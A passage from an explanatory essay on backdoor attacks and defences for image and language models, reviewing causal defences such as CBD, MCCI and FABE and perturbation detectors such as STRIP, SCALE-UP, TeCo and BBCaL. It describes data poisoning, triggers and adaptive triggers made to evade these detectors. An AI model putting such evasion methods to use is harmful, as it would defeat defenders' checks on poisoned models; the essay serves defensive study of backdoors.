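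Zhang and colleagues tested CBD against six attacks at a 10% poisoning rate. Besides the four above, they used the Dynamic attack, whose trigger changes from image to image, and SIG, a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes. On CIFAR-10, CBD reduced the average attack success rate from 99.65% to 1.60%. WaNet's rate remained the highest, at 4.24%. Clean accuracy averaged 87.0% with CBD, compared with 85.1% for undefended networks trained on the same poisoned data and 89.1% for a network trained on clean data. The average attack success rate with CBD was 1.82% on German traffic signs and 0.91% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, where they left out two attacks they could not reproduce.

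Poisoning more of the training data weakened the defence slightly. With half of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, the attack success rate was 1.47% for BadNets and 8.75% for WaNet.

A low attack success rate means only that a patched turtle doesn't get the label "dog"; it may still get a label other than "turtle". Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the network recovered the true label, but they projected the embeddings into two dimensions for BadNets on CIFAR-10. In the first network, the poisoned pictures formed their own cluster. In the second, they lay near clean pictures with the same true label, which suggests that this network classified them by content.

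Zhang and colleagues admit that the separation is incomplete. The first network may learn some content features in its five epochs, and the second may then lose some useful information when it is forced to be independent of the first. They also suspect that subtle triggers such as WaNet's warp are harder for the first network to learn, which would leave more of the trigger for the second.

### MCCI: a second input that indicates the attack

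Hu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Control through Causal Inference*, start from the same graph and aim directly at recovering labels. With their method, MCCI, they try to carry out the adjustment that Zhang and colleagues set aside. Because the adjustment formula contains P(Y | X, B), they conclude that a clean model needs two inputs, the picture and an indicator of whether someone has attacked it. In their view, a model that receives only the picture will learn the backdoor.

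The indicator is the picture's frequency spectrum. A discrete cosine transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Gradual changes of colour produce low frequencies, and sharp edges produce high ones. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, but many triggers leave high-frequency traces, either because they have sharp edges or because they make neighbouring pixels less similar.

MCCI has an image network, an ordinary classifier such as a ResNet, and a much smaller network that takes the picture's spectrum as input. A final layer combines the two embeddings into a label. Hu and colleagues train everything together on the poisoned data. At test time, the image network still receives the actual picture, trigger included, but they give the spectrum network a clean spectrum, either an average over 100 clean pictures or the spectrum of just one.

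The table gives the results with the averaged spectrum. LC is a clean-label attack, and TUAP adds a noise pattern computed to push pictures towards the target class.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: label recovery | ImageNet subset: attack success | ImageNet subset: label recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.50% | 85.64% | 0.48% | 70.44% |
| Blend | 1.94% | 80.05% | 2.58% | 66.94% |
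| WaNet | 15.54% | 75.98% | 0.06% | 60.20% |
| ISSBA | 1.02% | 78.93% | 0.01% | 28.16% |
| LC | 0.48% | 81.43% | 0.43% | 65.26% |
| TUAP | 0.73% | 85.18% | 10.16% | 60.65% |

On CIFAR-10, label recovery averages 81.2%, close to the average clean accuracy of 84.0%, so most pictures that the network classifies correctly without a trigger keep their label with one. On ImageNet, the ISSBA trigger almost never produces the target label, but only 28% of triggered pictures get their true label, compared with 71% of clean pictures. Most of the triggered pictures get some third label, which attack success rate does not measure. DBD, an older defence that Hu and colleagues ran for comparison, recovered the true label for 58% of these pictures. Those tests used no data augmentation. When Hu and colleagues added random crops and flips to the CIFAR-10 training, MCCI recovered more than 91% of labels for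 each of the first four attacks in the table.

They also tried the opposite replacement, giving clean pictures the average spectrum of poisoned ones. Together with the main results, this makes a two-by-two experiment in which the picture and the spectrum vary separately. For BadNets on CIFAR-10 it comes out as follows:

| | Clean spectrum | Poisoned spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 87% get the true label | 10% get the true label |
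| Triggered picture | 86% get the true label | 100% get the target label |

The 10% accuracy is what a ten-class network scores if it gives every picture the target label, so a poisoned spectrum overrides the picture in this network. The override must happen in the final layer, because when Hu and colleagues projected the image network's embeddings into two dimensions, the triggered pictures were already grouped by true class before any replacement. This arrangement is nearly the idealized design that Gu and colleagues sketched, in which a separate trigger detector overrules the classifier. With TUAP the override was weaker, and clean pictures with a poisoned spectrum still got their true label 62% of the time.

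The experiment provides little evidence about ordinary backdoored networks, because Hu and colleagues built the separation into MCCI's architecture. To get the true label from a network that someone else had already trained, a defender would have to look for it in that network's own activations.

### FABE and the front door

When nobody can observe the confounder, causal inference has another tool. Front-door adjustment, as Wienöbst, van der Zander and Liśkiewicz describe it in *Linear-Time Algorithms for Front-Door Adjustment in Causal Graphs*, uses observed mediators, variables through which the cause has its effect. The textbook case is smoking, which also appears in a University of Edinburgh lecture on the subject. The tobacco industry suggested that a gene might cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine, which would make the gene a confounder that nobody had measured. If smoking causes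 cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and the gene affects tar only by making people smoke, then measuring tar is enough. With X for smoking, M for tar and Y for cancer, the formula is:

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(Y \mid m, x')\,P(x')$$

The inner sum estimates the effect of tar on cancer, averaging over smokers and non-smokers to remove the gene's influence. The outer sum weights the results by how common tar is with or without smoking. Suppose half the population smokes, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. With tar, 30% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer, and without it, 20% and 10% do. The inner sum is 25% with tar and 15% without. The outer sum is 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 15% = 24% if everyone smoked, and 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 15% = 16% if nobody did. The raw cancer rates are 29% among smokers and 11% among non-smokers,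 so smoking accounts for 8 points of the 18-point difference and the gene for the rest.

*Causality Based Front-door Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to text. Its method, FABE, uses a second language model to rewrite each input while keeping the meaning, and the rewrite serves as the mediator. For example, if someone has hidden a trigger word in a film review, a rewrite could drop the word and keep the opinion. According to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), FABE has three modules. One samples the front-door variable, another estimates the causal effect, and the third searches for the front-door variable.

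Liu and colleagues tested FABE against triggers made of single tokens, whole sentences and sentence structures. FABE reduced the average attack success rate from 93.63% to 15.12%, whereas the best competing defence reduced it only to 66.61%. They call this a 2.91-fold improvement, the ratio of the two reductions (78.5 and 27.0 percentage points). Attacks still succeed much more often against FABE than against CBD on images, but FABE defends a model that already has a backdoor, while CBD trains a new model.

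Liu and colleagues say that FABE makes no assumptions about the form of the trigger, but choosing the right "diversity" setting requires some idea of what the trigger is. The instructions for its code, as hosted by AlphaNeural, recommend 0.1 for the word and sentence attacks and 1.0 for the attack that uses syntax. It makes sense that a defender has to push the rewriting model further from the original wording when the trigger is the structure of the sentence. The instructions also call for 24 hours of training on eight GPUs. *Enhancing Front-door Defense with Causal Effect Maximization in Large Language Models*, a later paper, criticizes front-door defences for how much computation they need and how they choose among candidate rewrites.

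In the published abstract of CBD, Zhang and colleagues also claim to learn their representations "by employing the front-door adjustment". Their training objective does not contain the front-door formula or anything that obviously approximates it.

### Labels are not outputs

All three defences work well in their authors' tests. It is less clear that they work for the causal reasons given.

The confounder graph describes how the training labels arose, not why the trained network gives its output, but the papers confuse the two. Zhang and colleagues define Y as the label but also describe a spurious path between the image and "the predicted label". Hu and colleagues treat the prediction as the outcome but explain the arrow from the attack to Y by saying that the attacker alters labels. Once the network is trained, an attacker can influence its output only by changing the image, so the graph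 at test time is the chain B → X → output.

That chain has no confounding path, so P(output | do(X)) and P(output | X) are the same thing. The patch is a real cause of the output, and "spurious" can only describe its relation to the true label. (In *BBCaL*, Hu and colleagues draw a similar graph for a trained network at test time.)

The confounder graph may still be useful for training, because a defender wants the network to learn how content relates to true labels and the poisoned examples misrepresent that relation. But the graph is a worse fit for clean-label attacks such as SIG, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class. The label then helps determine which pictures the attacker alters, so the arrow runs from Y to B rather than from B to Y. CBD nonetheless reduced SIG's success rate to 0.25% on CIFAR-10, the lowest of the six attacks.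 On the traffic signs, SIG had the highest rate, 5.41%. The graph's fit to an attack therefore seems to be a poor predictor of CBD's success against it.

FABE has a version of the same problem. Annotators labelled the original texts before any rewrite existed, so a rewrite cannot have carried the effect of the text on those labels. At test time, if the backdoored model reads only the rewrite, the rewrite does carry the whole effect of the text on the output, but this output has no confounder to adjust for. On this view, the defence's success depends on whether the rewrite drops the trigger. Liu and colleagues report that ablations testing the effect of each module show the importance of the front-door criterion and formula. However, a drop in performance without a module would show only that the module is useful, not that it removes confounding.

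### Pictures that never occur without an attack

The adjustment formula also requires data that a poisoned training set does not contain. To apply it to a patched turtle, a defender needs P(Y | X, B = 0), the distribution of labels for a patched turtle when there is no attack, but every patched picture in the training set comes from the attacker. This violates positivity, which here requires every image to have some chance of occurring both with an attack and without one. Hu and colleagues list positivity among their assumptions and explain in their appendix that violating it means "conditioning on an event with zero probability", but they offer no argument that triggered images satisfy it.

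Taken literally, positivity fails for almost any photograph because no two are identical, but classifiers still work by generalizing from similar pictures. For a patched turtle with B = 0, the most similar clean examples are turtles without a patch. Using them assumes that a small square in the corner doesn't change what the animal is. This assumption is very reasonable, but it comes from what people know about pictures. The training data cannot support it, because the square always appears with the label "dog".

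Some triggers would meet the condition. If the trigger were an ordinary pair of sunglasses, the clean data might include people wearing the same sunglasses, labeled with their own names. A defender who knew B could then estimate both terms of the formula.

Even if positivity held, the formula would give a different result from MCCI, because it averages over B and so gives the attacker's label a weight equal to the poisoning rate. At a rate of 10%, the patched turtle would come out as 90% "turtle" and 10% "dog", but at 70% it would be 30% "turtle" and 70% "dog", and the adjusted classifier would answer "dog". MCCI instead sets B to 0, meaning "no attack", and uses the resulting label. Hu and colleagues describe this as a counterfactual question about what the label would be if the picture were clean. They tested MCCI against BadNets at poisoning rates from 5% to 70%, and label recovery averaged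 81%. Setting B to 0 is the better choice for a defender, but it makes the positivity problem worse because the result then depends entirely on the one term for which there are no data.

### A spectrum that comes from the picture

The indicator in MCCI has a problem of its own. B is supposed to be a cause of the picture, but the spectrum is a function of the picture. Anyone who has the picture can compute its spectrum, so learning the spectrum tells them nothing new:

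$$P(Y \mid X, \text{spectrum}(X)) = P(Y \mid X)$$

Ordinary training estimates the right-hand side, and that training produces the backdoor. Hu and colleagues' own definition of a valid adjustment set excludes descendants of the image, and a quantity calculated from the image is a descendant.

MCCI shares this with other causal methods. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), a survey of such methods, explains that the confounder in machine-learning problems is typically unobserved, and describes a workaround that reverses the arrow between the confounder and the input. The reversal makes adjustment practical for images, but it also changes the graph that was supposed to justify the adjustment.

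The spectrum may still help in another way, by putting a trigger's high-frequency traces in a form that a six-layer network can detect. A picture can contain information that a small network has trouble extracting, and the cosine transform makes these traces easier to extract. This benefit concerns what networks learn easily, and the adjustment formula does not depend on it.

### Why the defences work anyway

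In the toy example, the additive trigger raised the score for "ship" by 9 on a picture whose content gave "cat" 6 points and "ship" 1. Suppose the classifier adds the scores from an image branch and a spectrum branch. The 9 points could come from either branch or from both. Each possibility fits the training set equally well, because the trigger is in the picture exactly when its traces are in the spectrum.

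The split matters when the defender substitutes a clean spectrum, because this removes only the spectrum branch's share of the trigger's effect. If the image branch supplies all 9 points, "ship" still wins by 10 to 6. If it supplies 4, "cat" wins by 6 to 5, and if it supplies none, "cat" wins by 6 to 1. So the defence works only if training happens to put most of the trigger's effect in the spectrum branch. This is another form of the positivity problem. Because the data do not determine the split, it must depend on something about the networks.

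Early learning is the most likely explanation. Hu and colleagues suggest that the small spectrum network's predictions quickly account for most of the reduction in loss on the poisoned examples, so the image network can barely reduce the loss further by learning the trigger. They kept the spectrum network small so that it could learn simple patterns but not complex content. CBD also relies on early learning, but it trains its first network briefly and then gives little weight to what that network has learned.

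A variant of MCCI supports this explanation. Hu and colleagues had each network predict a label separately and trained them on a weighted sum of the two predictions. At test time, they discarded the spectrum network and used the image network alone, with no replacement spectrum and no counterfactual question. On CIFAR-10, attack success was at most 3% across the six attacks, and label recovery ranged from 76% to 85%, about the same as before. The image network had evidently not learned much of the backdoor. A comparison to regression, where including a confounder among the predictors corrects the estimates for the others, does not support the causal account here. Regression cannot separate two predictors that always occur together, as the trigger and its spectral traces do.

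The defences also depend on training details that the causal graph does not represent. When Hu and colleagues re-ran CBD on CIFAR-10, the Blend attack succeeded 97.0% of the time without data augmentation and 5.6% of the time with random crops and flips. ISSBA's success rate rose from 14.0% without augmentation to 91.0% with it. The attacker alters images and labels in the same way in every case, so the confounder graph stays the same, but augmentation changes which patterns the networks learn and when. Hu and colleagues were proposing a competing method, and they used a different network and CBD's default settings, while Zhang and colleagues used augmentation throughout and tuned the length of the first stage. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that CBD removes confounding as such.

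If the defence depends on early learning, a trigger that the auxiliary network fails to learn should defeat it. Zhang and colleagues say that CBD becomes ineffective if the auxiliary network misses the trigger. They tried to build such an attack by adding noise to the poisoned pictures to slow learning. With BadNets, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on an undefended network but only 4.3% of the time against CBD. They argue that the noise stopped working once the defender trained a new network from different random weights. If so, the experiment did not test CBD against a trigger that networks learn slowly.

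Hu and colleagues attacked their own method more successfully. Blurring the poisoned pictures to remove high frequencies made little difference to attack success, which was between 1.6% and 5.1%, but label recovery fell to between 64% and 76%. They then optimized a smooth trigger that leaves few high-frequency traces, which produced the target label 99.34% of the time. Label recovery was 10%, roughly what a network that always gives the target label would score if the test includes pictures from the target class. Fine-tuning the network on 25 clean pictures for ten epochs reduced attack success to 6.5% and raised label recovery to 75%.

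They treat the smooth trigger as a limitation of the spectrum, not of the adjustment, and expect that a better detector could replace the spectrum. A reliable detector would help, but a defender who had one could also just discard the poisoned examples. In an appendix, they attribute the division of labour between the two networks to a mixture of theory and "intentional empirical design", and acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that it will occur.

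## Perturbing the whole input to see whether the prediction holds

A defender who downloads a trained classifier can't clean its training data. She may have only a suspicious picture and the classifier's label for it. She doesn't know where the trigger is, or whether the picture has one, so she can't remove it or paste it onto another picture. She can still perturb the whole picture and run the classifier again.

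Enough damage to a picture's content should change the label if the content produced it, but should make no difference if a trigger overrides the content. A label that survives heavy damage is therefore suspicious, although the test is imperfect because the damage also reaches the trigger.

Researchers usually rate such tests by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random triggered input a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the detector usually rates clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones.

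### Superimposing other pictures

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, lay other pictures over the suspicious one and observe how much the predictions vary. The measure is entropy. If the classifier gives a blended copy the probability p_k for label k, the entropy of that copy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A copy that the classifier labels "dog" with a probability of 0.98 and "cat" with 0.02 has an entropy of 0.14 bits. A copy for which it gives four labels equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits. The defender averages the entropy over many copies (Hu and colleagues used 100 when they ran STRIP for comparison). An ordinary classifier's predictions depend on its input, so blending in trucks and horses should scatter them, and a low average suggests a trigger.

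STRIP comes closer than most of these tests to the two-by-two design, because it adds competing content as well as weakening the original. But the added picture also covers the trigger. *MISA* (2021) shows cases where the clean picture has white pixels at the trigger's location, so adding the two pictures cancels the trigger and the classifier no longer predicts the target label. With triggers in the main part of the image, triggered pictures could even have higher entropy than clean ones.

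STRIP also fails on subtler attacks. Guo and colleagues compared it with their own method, SCALE-UP, on CIFAR-10. STRIP's AUROC was 0.989 for BadNets but 0.475 for WaNet and 0.498 for ISSBA.

STRIP did little better, at 0.617, on the backdoor whose trigger works only on pictures from one class. If that class is cats, laying a truck over the cat hides something the trigger depends on, so the prediction doesn't stay on the target label. STRIP fails as a detector here, but it correctly shows that the trigger doesn't override the picture's content, since the trigger works only when there is a cat.

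### Multiplying the pixel values

SCALE-UP requires only labels, not probabilities. The defender multiplies every pixel value by each number n in a set S, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and caps the results at maximum brightness. The score is the share of these copies that keep the original label:

$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \mathbb{1}\{C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\}$$

C(x) is the label the classifier gives to picture x, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the two labels agree. A picture that keeps its label in four of the five copies scores 0.8.

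As a control, Guo and colleagues ran clean and triggered pictures through a network trained without poisoned data. Its confidence in the original label fell for both kinds as the pictures got brighter. In the backdoored networks, confidence fell for the clean pictures but stayed fairly steady for the triggered ones. The steadiness therefore came from the poisoned training, not simply from the triggers being easy to see in an overexposed picture.

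Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP had an average AUROC of 0.928. It reached 0.918 on WaNet and 0.945 on ISSBA, the two attacks on which STRIP did no better than guessing.

SCALE-UP's failures come mostly from how multiplying pixel values changes a picture. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) examines pictures that SCALE-UP's score misjudges. Some triggers vanish when their pixels reach the maximum value, and others blend into a background that has become equally bright. The Blend overlay had practically disappeared from a CIFAR-10 picture at seven times the original brightness, and the scores of Blend's triggered pictures were indistinguishable from those of clean ones. Some clean pictures kept their predicted labels because the object was dark enough to stay visible. At least one washed out completely, and the network still gave it the same label as before.

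Guo and colleagues also report that SCALE-UP may fail on simple datasets such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. They suspect that networks fit the clean images in these datasets so closely that the predictions for those images also stay the same when the images are perturbed.

Two of SCALE-UP's successes are as hard to reconcile with the causal reading as the failures are. It had an AUROC of 0.971 on the one-class trigger, which doesn't override the content. Brightening leaves the cat recognizable, so the patch and the cat can still produce the target label together. When Guo and colleagues cut the BadNets poisoning rate to 0.4%, fewer than 70% of triggered pictures received the target label, and the content overrode the trigger in the rest. SCALE-UP still detected the successful ones with an AUROC above 0.95. A label can evidently survive brightening even when the trigger doesn't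 override content across the test set.

### Comparing kinds of damage

In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) noticed that triggers withstand some kinds of corruption much better than others. The predicted labels of clean images tend to change at about the same severity whether the corruption is noise, blur or something else. Their method, TeCo, applies 15 common corruptions at five levels of severity. For each corruption, it records the level at which the label first changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

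Suppose there were only four corruptions. A clean turtle image might lose its label at levels 3, 3, 4 and 4, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. A patched turtle image might keep the label "dog" at every level of two corruptions, each recorded as 6, but lose it at level 1 of the third and level 2 of the fourth. Its standard deviation would be about 2.3. On average, the two images keep their labels up to about the same level, so a test of stability alone would not distinguish them.

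Across five datasets, seven attacks and several kinds of network, TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.943. Its weakest result was 0.682, for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a small transformer-based network. TeCo is also slow because one picture can require 75 damaged copies.

TeCo uses a different logic from the other tests, and it is least able to detect the trigger that best fits the idea of override. Such a trigger would survive every corruption at every level, so it would score 6 on all fifteen corruptions. The standard deviation would then be zero, and the input would look perfectly clean.

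### BBCaL: rising noise and the first change of label

Hu and colleagues' BBCaL accounts for fragile triggers differently, by treating labels as suspicious if they change unusually early or last unusually long.

The defender makes seven copies of a picture and adds random Gaussian noise to them, with magnitudes that rise from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. Copy j is

$$\tilde{x}^j = x + \alpha_j\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, I)$$

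where α_j is the magnitude and ε is the noise. The first copy is the untouched picture. The classifier labels all seven, and the defender looks for the first change, which Hu and colleagues call the flip position.

Their formula gives the position of the first copy with a new label, while the algorithm in their appendix gives the position just before it. The algorithm's version also covers pictures that never change label, so the example below uses it. Here is how three pictures of the same turtle might come out when the target label is "dog":

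| Noise | Clean | With a patch | With an ISSBA trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | turtle | dog | dog |
| 0.2 | turtle | dog | turtle |
| 0.4 | turtle | dog | turtle |
| 0.6 | turtle | dog | turtle |
| 0.8 | frog | dog | frog |
| 1.0 | frog | dog | frog |
| 1.2 | bird | dog | bird |
| Flip position | 4 | 7 | 1 |

BBCaL accepts the clean turtle and rejects the other two. Hu and colleagues set the limits at 1 and 6 and call any score within that range clean. Taken literally, that rule would accept the ISSBA picture, because no score can be lower than 1, so a score at either limit presumably counts as suspicious.

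The first test of the idea, on CIFAR-10, used noise of magnitude up to 6, five times the strongest that BBCaL uses. Accuracy on clean images declined steadily as the noise increased. The BadNets and Blend triggers kept producing the target label almost regardless of the noise, while the WaNet and ISSBA triggers stopped working after a small amount.

### Why some triggers break at once

Hu and colleagues explain the difference by regrouping a sum. Write δ(x) for the change that the attacker makes to picture x, and n for the noise. The noisy triggered picture is then

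$$\big(x + \delta(x)\big) + n = (x + n) + \delta(x)$$

The right-hand side is a new, noisy picture with the old trigger on it. A sample-agnostic trigger works on any picture, so it should work on this one. A sample-specific trigger made for x should fail, because x + n is a different picture.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't settle what the classifier will do. With a patch, δ(x) replaces the original pixels, so after regrouping, the patched area contains the patch plus noise. The trigger is no longer quite the one the attacker used. It keeps working because the network tolerates a noisy patch, which is a fact about the network that the equation can't supply. (Their kernel-regression proof doesn't supply it for sample-specific triggers either, since it assumes that such triggers fail on the noisy picture.)

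WaNet fits the explanation badly. Hu and colleagues class it as sample-specific because the changes to the pixels differ between pictures, but Nguyen and Tran apply the same warp to every picture, and it works on nearly all of them. The warp would also bend any noise already added to a picture of a turtle, but BBCaL adds its noise after the warp. WaNet's trigger may break because this unwarped noise hides the slight distortions that the network has learned to recognize.

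Faintness could explain ISSBA's result as well. The celebrity faces in Li and colleagues' experiments would be a good test, because a pattern made for one face nearly always worked on others. Noise should break the triggers on these faces if ISSBA triggers break because they are faint, but not if they break because each is made for one picture. Hu and colleagues did not test faces.

Their causal graph offers little help here, because it gives the attack a direct arrow to the prediction that doesn't exist at test time.

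### Results on nine attacks

Hu and colleagues tested BBCaL against nine attacks on each of CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. BBCaL's average AUROC was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on the other two. On the same three datasets, STRIP averaged 0.75, 0.69 and 0.66, respectively, and SCALE-UP averaged 0.70, 0.67 and 0.64. STRIP did better than BBCaL on plain patches, scoring 0.98 to BBCaL's 0.91 for BadNets on CIFAR-10.

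Hu and colleagues also trained one CIFAR-10 network with both a BadNets and a WaNet backdoor. BBCaL's AUROC was again 0.91, and they explain that the two triggers have scores at opposite ends of the range. Two triggers in the same network can therefore differ in whether they survive noise, even though the same target-independent content features are available.

These figures look worse at a fixed threshold. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, BBCaL caught all the triggered pictures, but 15% of the pictures it rejected were clean. If the test contained equal numbers of each, as the results for the weaker detectors suggest, BBCaL rejected about 18% of clean pictures. At that rate, if one picture in a hundred had a trigger, about one rejection in 18 would be correct. Many clean pictures evidently keep or lose their labels at the same positions as triggered ones.

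BBCaL was weaker on two attacks that change the look of the whole picture. Filter applies a photographic filter, and DFST uses style transfer to make the picture look as if it was taken at sunset. Pictures altered by these attacks have scores closer to those of clean pictures. The classifier still predicts the target label when a little noise is added, unlike with WaNet, but it takes less noise to change this prediction than to change the prediction for a clean picture. Hu and colleagues suggest that these triggers are themselves semantic features, but simpler than those of the original object.

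### The verdict depends on the perturbation

Noise is a choice, and Hu and colleagues tried two others on CIFAR-10. One was mixing the suspicious picture with other images, and the other was masking random parts of it. The AUROC for each was as follows:

| Attack | Trigger | Mixing | Masking | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Blend | faint overlay | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
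| WaNet | slight warp | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| ISSBA | pattern made for each image | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Label-Clean | perturbation, with labels unchanged | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| SIG | faint stripes | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Adaptive Blend | overlay split into pieces for training | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Filter | photographic filter | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| DFST | sunset style | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

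Mixing is the best choice for BadNets but nearly useless for DFST, where it scores 0.57 against 0.90 for noise. Noise performs most consistently of the three across attacks, which is a good reason for a defender to prefer it. The table also gives a reason to be cautious about causal claims, because the evidence for a trigger changes from column to column even though each row covers a single attack, and whether that attack's trigger overrides the content stays the same.

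Putting BBCaL and SCALE-UP side by side makes the conflict plainer. This is roughly how the target label behaves under each kind of damage:

| Attack | Brighter pixels | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | holds | holds |
| Blend | holds no better than a clean label | holds |
| WaNet | holds | breaks early |
| ISSBA | holds | breaks early |

A label that holds under perturbation does not prove that the trigger overrides the image's content. ISSBA's label holds when pixel values are multiplied but not when noise is added, and Blend's does the reverse. A much simpler explanation is that noise destroys ISSBA's fine pattern and multiplication washes out Blend's overlay.

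The scoring rule matters too. Guo and colleagues tried replacing multiplication with noise in SCALE-UP, and on CIFAR-10 the AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.497 for WaNet and from 0.945 to 0.421 for ISSBA. Hu and colleagues got 0.95 for both attacks with noise. SCALE-UP treats only stability as suspicious, so a trigger that breaks early makes a picture look clean, whereas BBCaL treats the same early change as a sign of attack. (The networks differed as well. For this comparison, Guo and colleagues trained theirs to respond to noisy pictures much as clean networks do.)

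Changing the network can reverse the result even when the attack, the data and the perturbation stay the same. Liu and colleagues ran STRIP on a 200-class subset of ImageNet against an attack that makes a new trigger for each input. The AUROC was 0.421 on a convolutional network and 0.944 on a transformer. Attackers who know which perturbation a defender uses can also train a backdoor to behave differently under it, though this often weakens the attack somewhat.

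### Tests on newer models and other kinds of data

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 have mostly found these detectors less reliable than their original papers did. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on vision transformers against attacks whose patches the attacker optimizes for the model. On three such attacks, BadViT, TrojViT and BadCLIP, TeCo's AUROC was 0.63, 0.51 and 0.89, and SCALE-UP's was 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66. TeCo averaged 0.985 on a transformer in Liu and colleagues' own tests, so the attacks probably matter more here than the type of network.

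The clearest failures are on audio classifiers, where *STEP* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.50 for SCALE-UP against all seven attacks. Audio models routinely adjust each recording to a standard volume before processing it, so turning up the volume doesn't change what reaches the network. The defender has therefore made no intervention, and an unchanged label is no evidence for or against a trigger.

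STRIP, by contrast, was almost perfect against two attacks that add the same sound to every recording. TeCo averaged 0.23 and was below 0.22 on six of the seven attacks. Scores this consistently low mean that TeCo's measure does separate triggered recordings from clean ones, but in the opposite direction from the one intended. The triggered recordings must have responded more evenly to different corruptions than the clean ones did, as one would expect if the triggers survived nearly every corruption.

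*IDEA* (2026) adapted STRIP and SCALE-UP to agents that operate apps through a graphical interface. It set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of clean steps would raise an alarm. SCALE-UP then raised no alarms on clean or triggered steps, because so many clean steps had perfectly stable predictions that the threshold had to be the highest possible score, which no step could exceed. STRIP detected 94% of steps with a patch trigger but at most 17% with any other kind. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found both STRIP and TeCo ineffective in semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel instead of the whole image.

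*RPP* (2026) reports that even in ordinary image classification, STRIP and SCALE-UP both got much worse as the classes in a dataset became more unequal in size. IBD-PSC, a newer method that multiplies the network's parameters instead of the pixels, also got much worse, although *TED++* (2025) counts it among the most effective defences. One possible reason is that a network trained mostly on one class falls back on that label when a picture becomes hard to read. Clean pictures from the large class would then keep their labels however much the defender damaged them.

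### Stable labels and early flips as evidence

A clean picture, like a patched one, can keep its predicted label under noise because its score for that label is far above the others. A large, sharp photograph of a ship may still be recognizable in the noisiest of the seven copies, and BBCaL would then reject it. Stability measures how far an input is from a decision boundary under one kind of perturbation, and a trigger is only one possible reason for a large distance.

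Even when a picture certainly has a trigger, a stable label doesn't show whether the trigger overrides the content or just contributes strongly to the prediction. Noise makes the content fainter, and both the additive and the gated toy classifiers keep predicting "ship" as the cat gets fainter. Distinguishing them would require making the cat clearer, which noise can't do.

An early flip is better evidence than a stable label, but it supports a different claim. If a little noise changes the prediction from "dog" back to "turtle", and the same noise leaves a clean turtle's label unchanged, the noise has probably disabled the trigger without doing much to the content. This supports the claim that the trigger caused "dog". It is not evidence against override, because before anyone added noise, the trigger may have fixed the label regardless of what the picture showed.

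Someone who has the attacker's tools can separate the effect of damaging the content from the effect of damaging the trigger by adding noise to the clean picture before applying the trigger. This damages the content but leaves the trigger intact. Li and colleagues ran an extreme version of this test by applying ISSBA triggers to random noise, which almost always produced the target label. The same kind of trigger fails almost immediately when noise is added after the trigger.

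## Removing, moving and replacing parts of the input

Noise and superimposed pictures damage both the trigger and the content. An experimenter can test more precisely whether the label depends on one part of a picture by changing only that part. But she has to find the part first and then put something in its place.

### Two tests on one picture

The backdoored network assigns the label "dog" to the picture of a turtle with a coloured square in the corner. To test whether the square is necessary for that label, the experimenter removes it and runs the network again. If the network now outputs "turtle", the square was necessary for "dog", and the remaining content features are enough for the true label.

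To test whether the square is sufficient, she pastes it into the same corner of a hundred photographs of other animals and counts how many the classifier labels "dog".

The two tests can give different results. Suppose the picture has two squares and either one is enough to produce the label "dog". Removing one leaves the label unchanged, so that square is sufficient but not necessary, like the match in Halpern's forest fire example. A trigger that works only on turtles is necessary but not sufficient, because removing it brings back the label "turtle" but pasting it onto a horse has no effect.

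Only the sufficiency test directly checks whether the trigger overrides the content, because it keeps the trigger and varies the content. A trigger can pass the necessity test even if it only just changes the output. In the toy example, the cat's content gave "cat" 6 points and "ship" 1. An additive trigger worth only 6 points would raise "ship" to 7, enough to change the output to "ship", and removing the trigger would restore "cat". But the same trigger would fail on an image with a slightly clearer cat.

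### Pasting a region into other pictures

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, automate the sufficiency test for a defender who doesn't know where the trigger is. They get a candidate region from Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heatmap of the places in a picture that support a given label. The last layers of an image network contain feature maps, coarse grids that record where each learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly the label's score responds to it, adds the maps, and keeps the positive part:

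$$\text{heatmap} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i A_i\Big)$$

A_i is a feature map, α_i is the average gradient of the label's score with respect to that map, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. SentiNet keeps every part of the picture where the heatmap exceeds 15% of its maximum. For the patched turtle, that region might include some of the shell as well as the square, so SentiNet also draws heatmaps for other labels that the classifier gives to segments of the picture, such as "turtle", and subtracts them.

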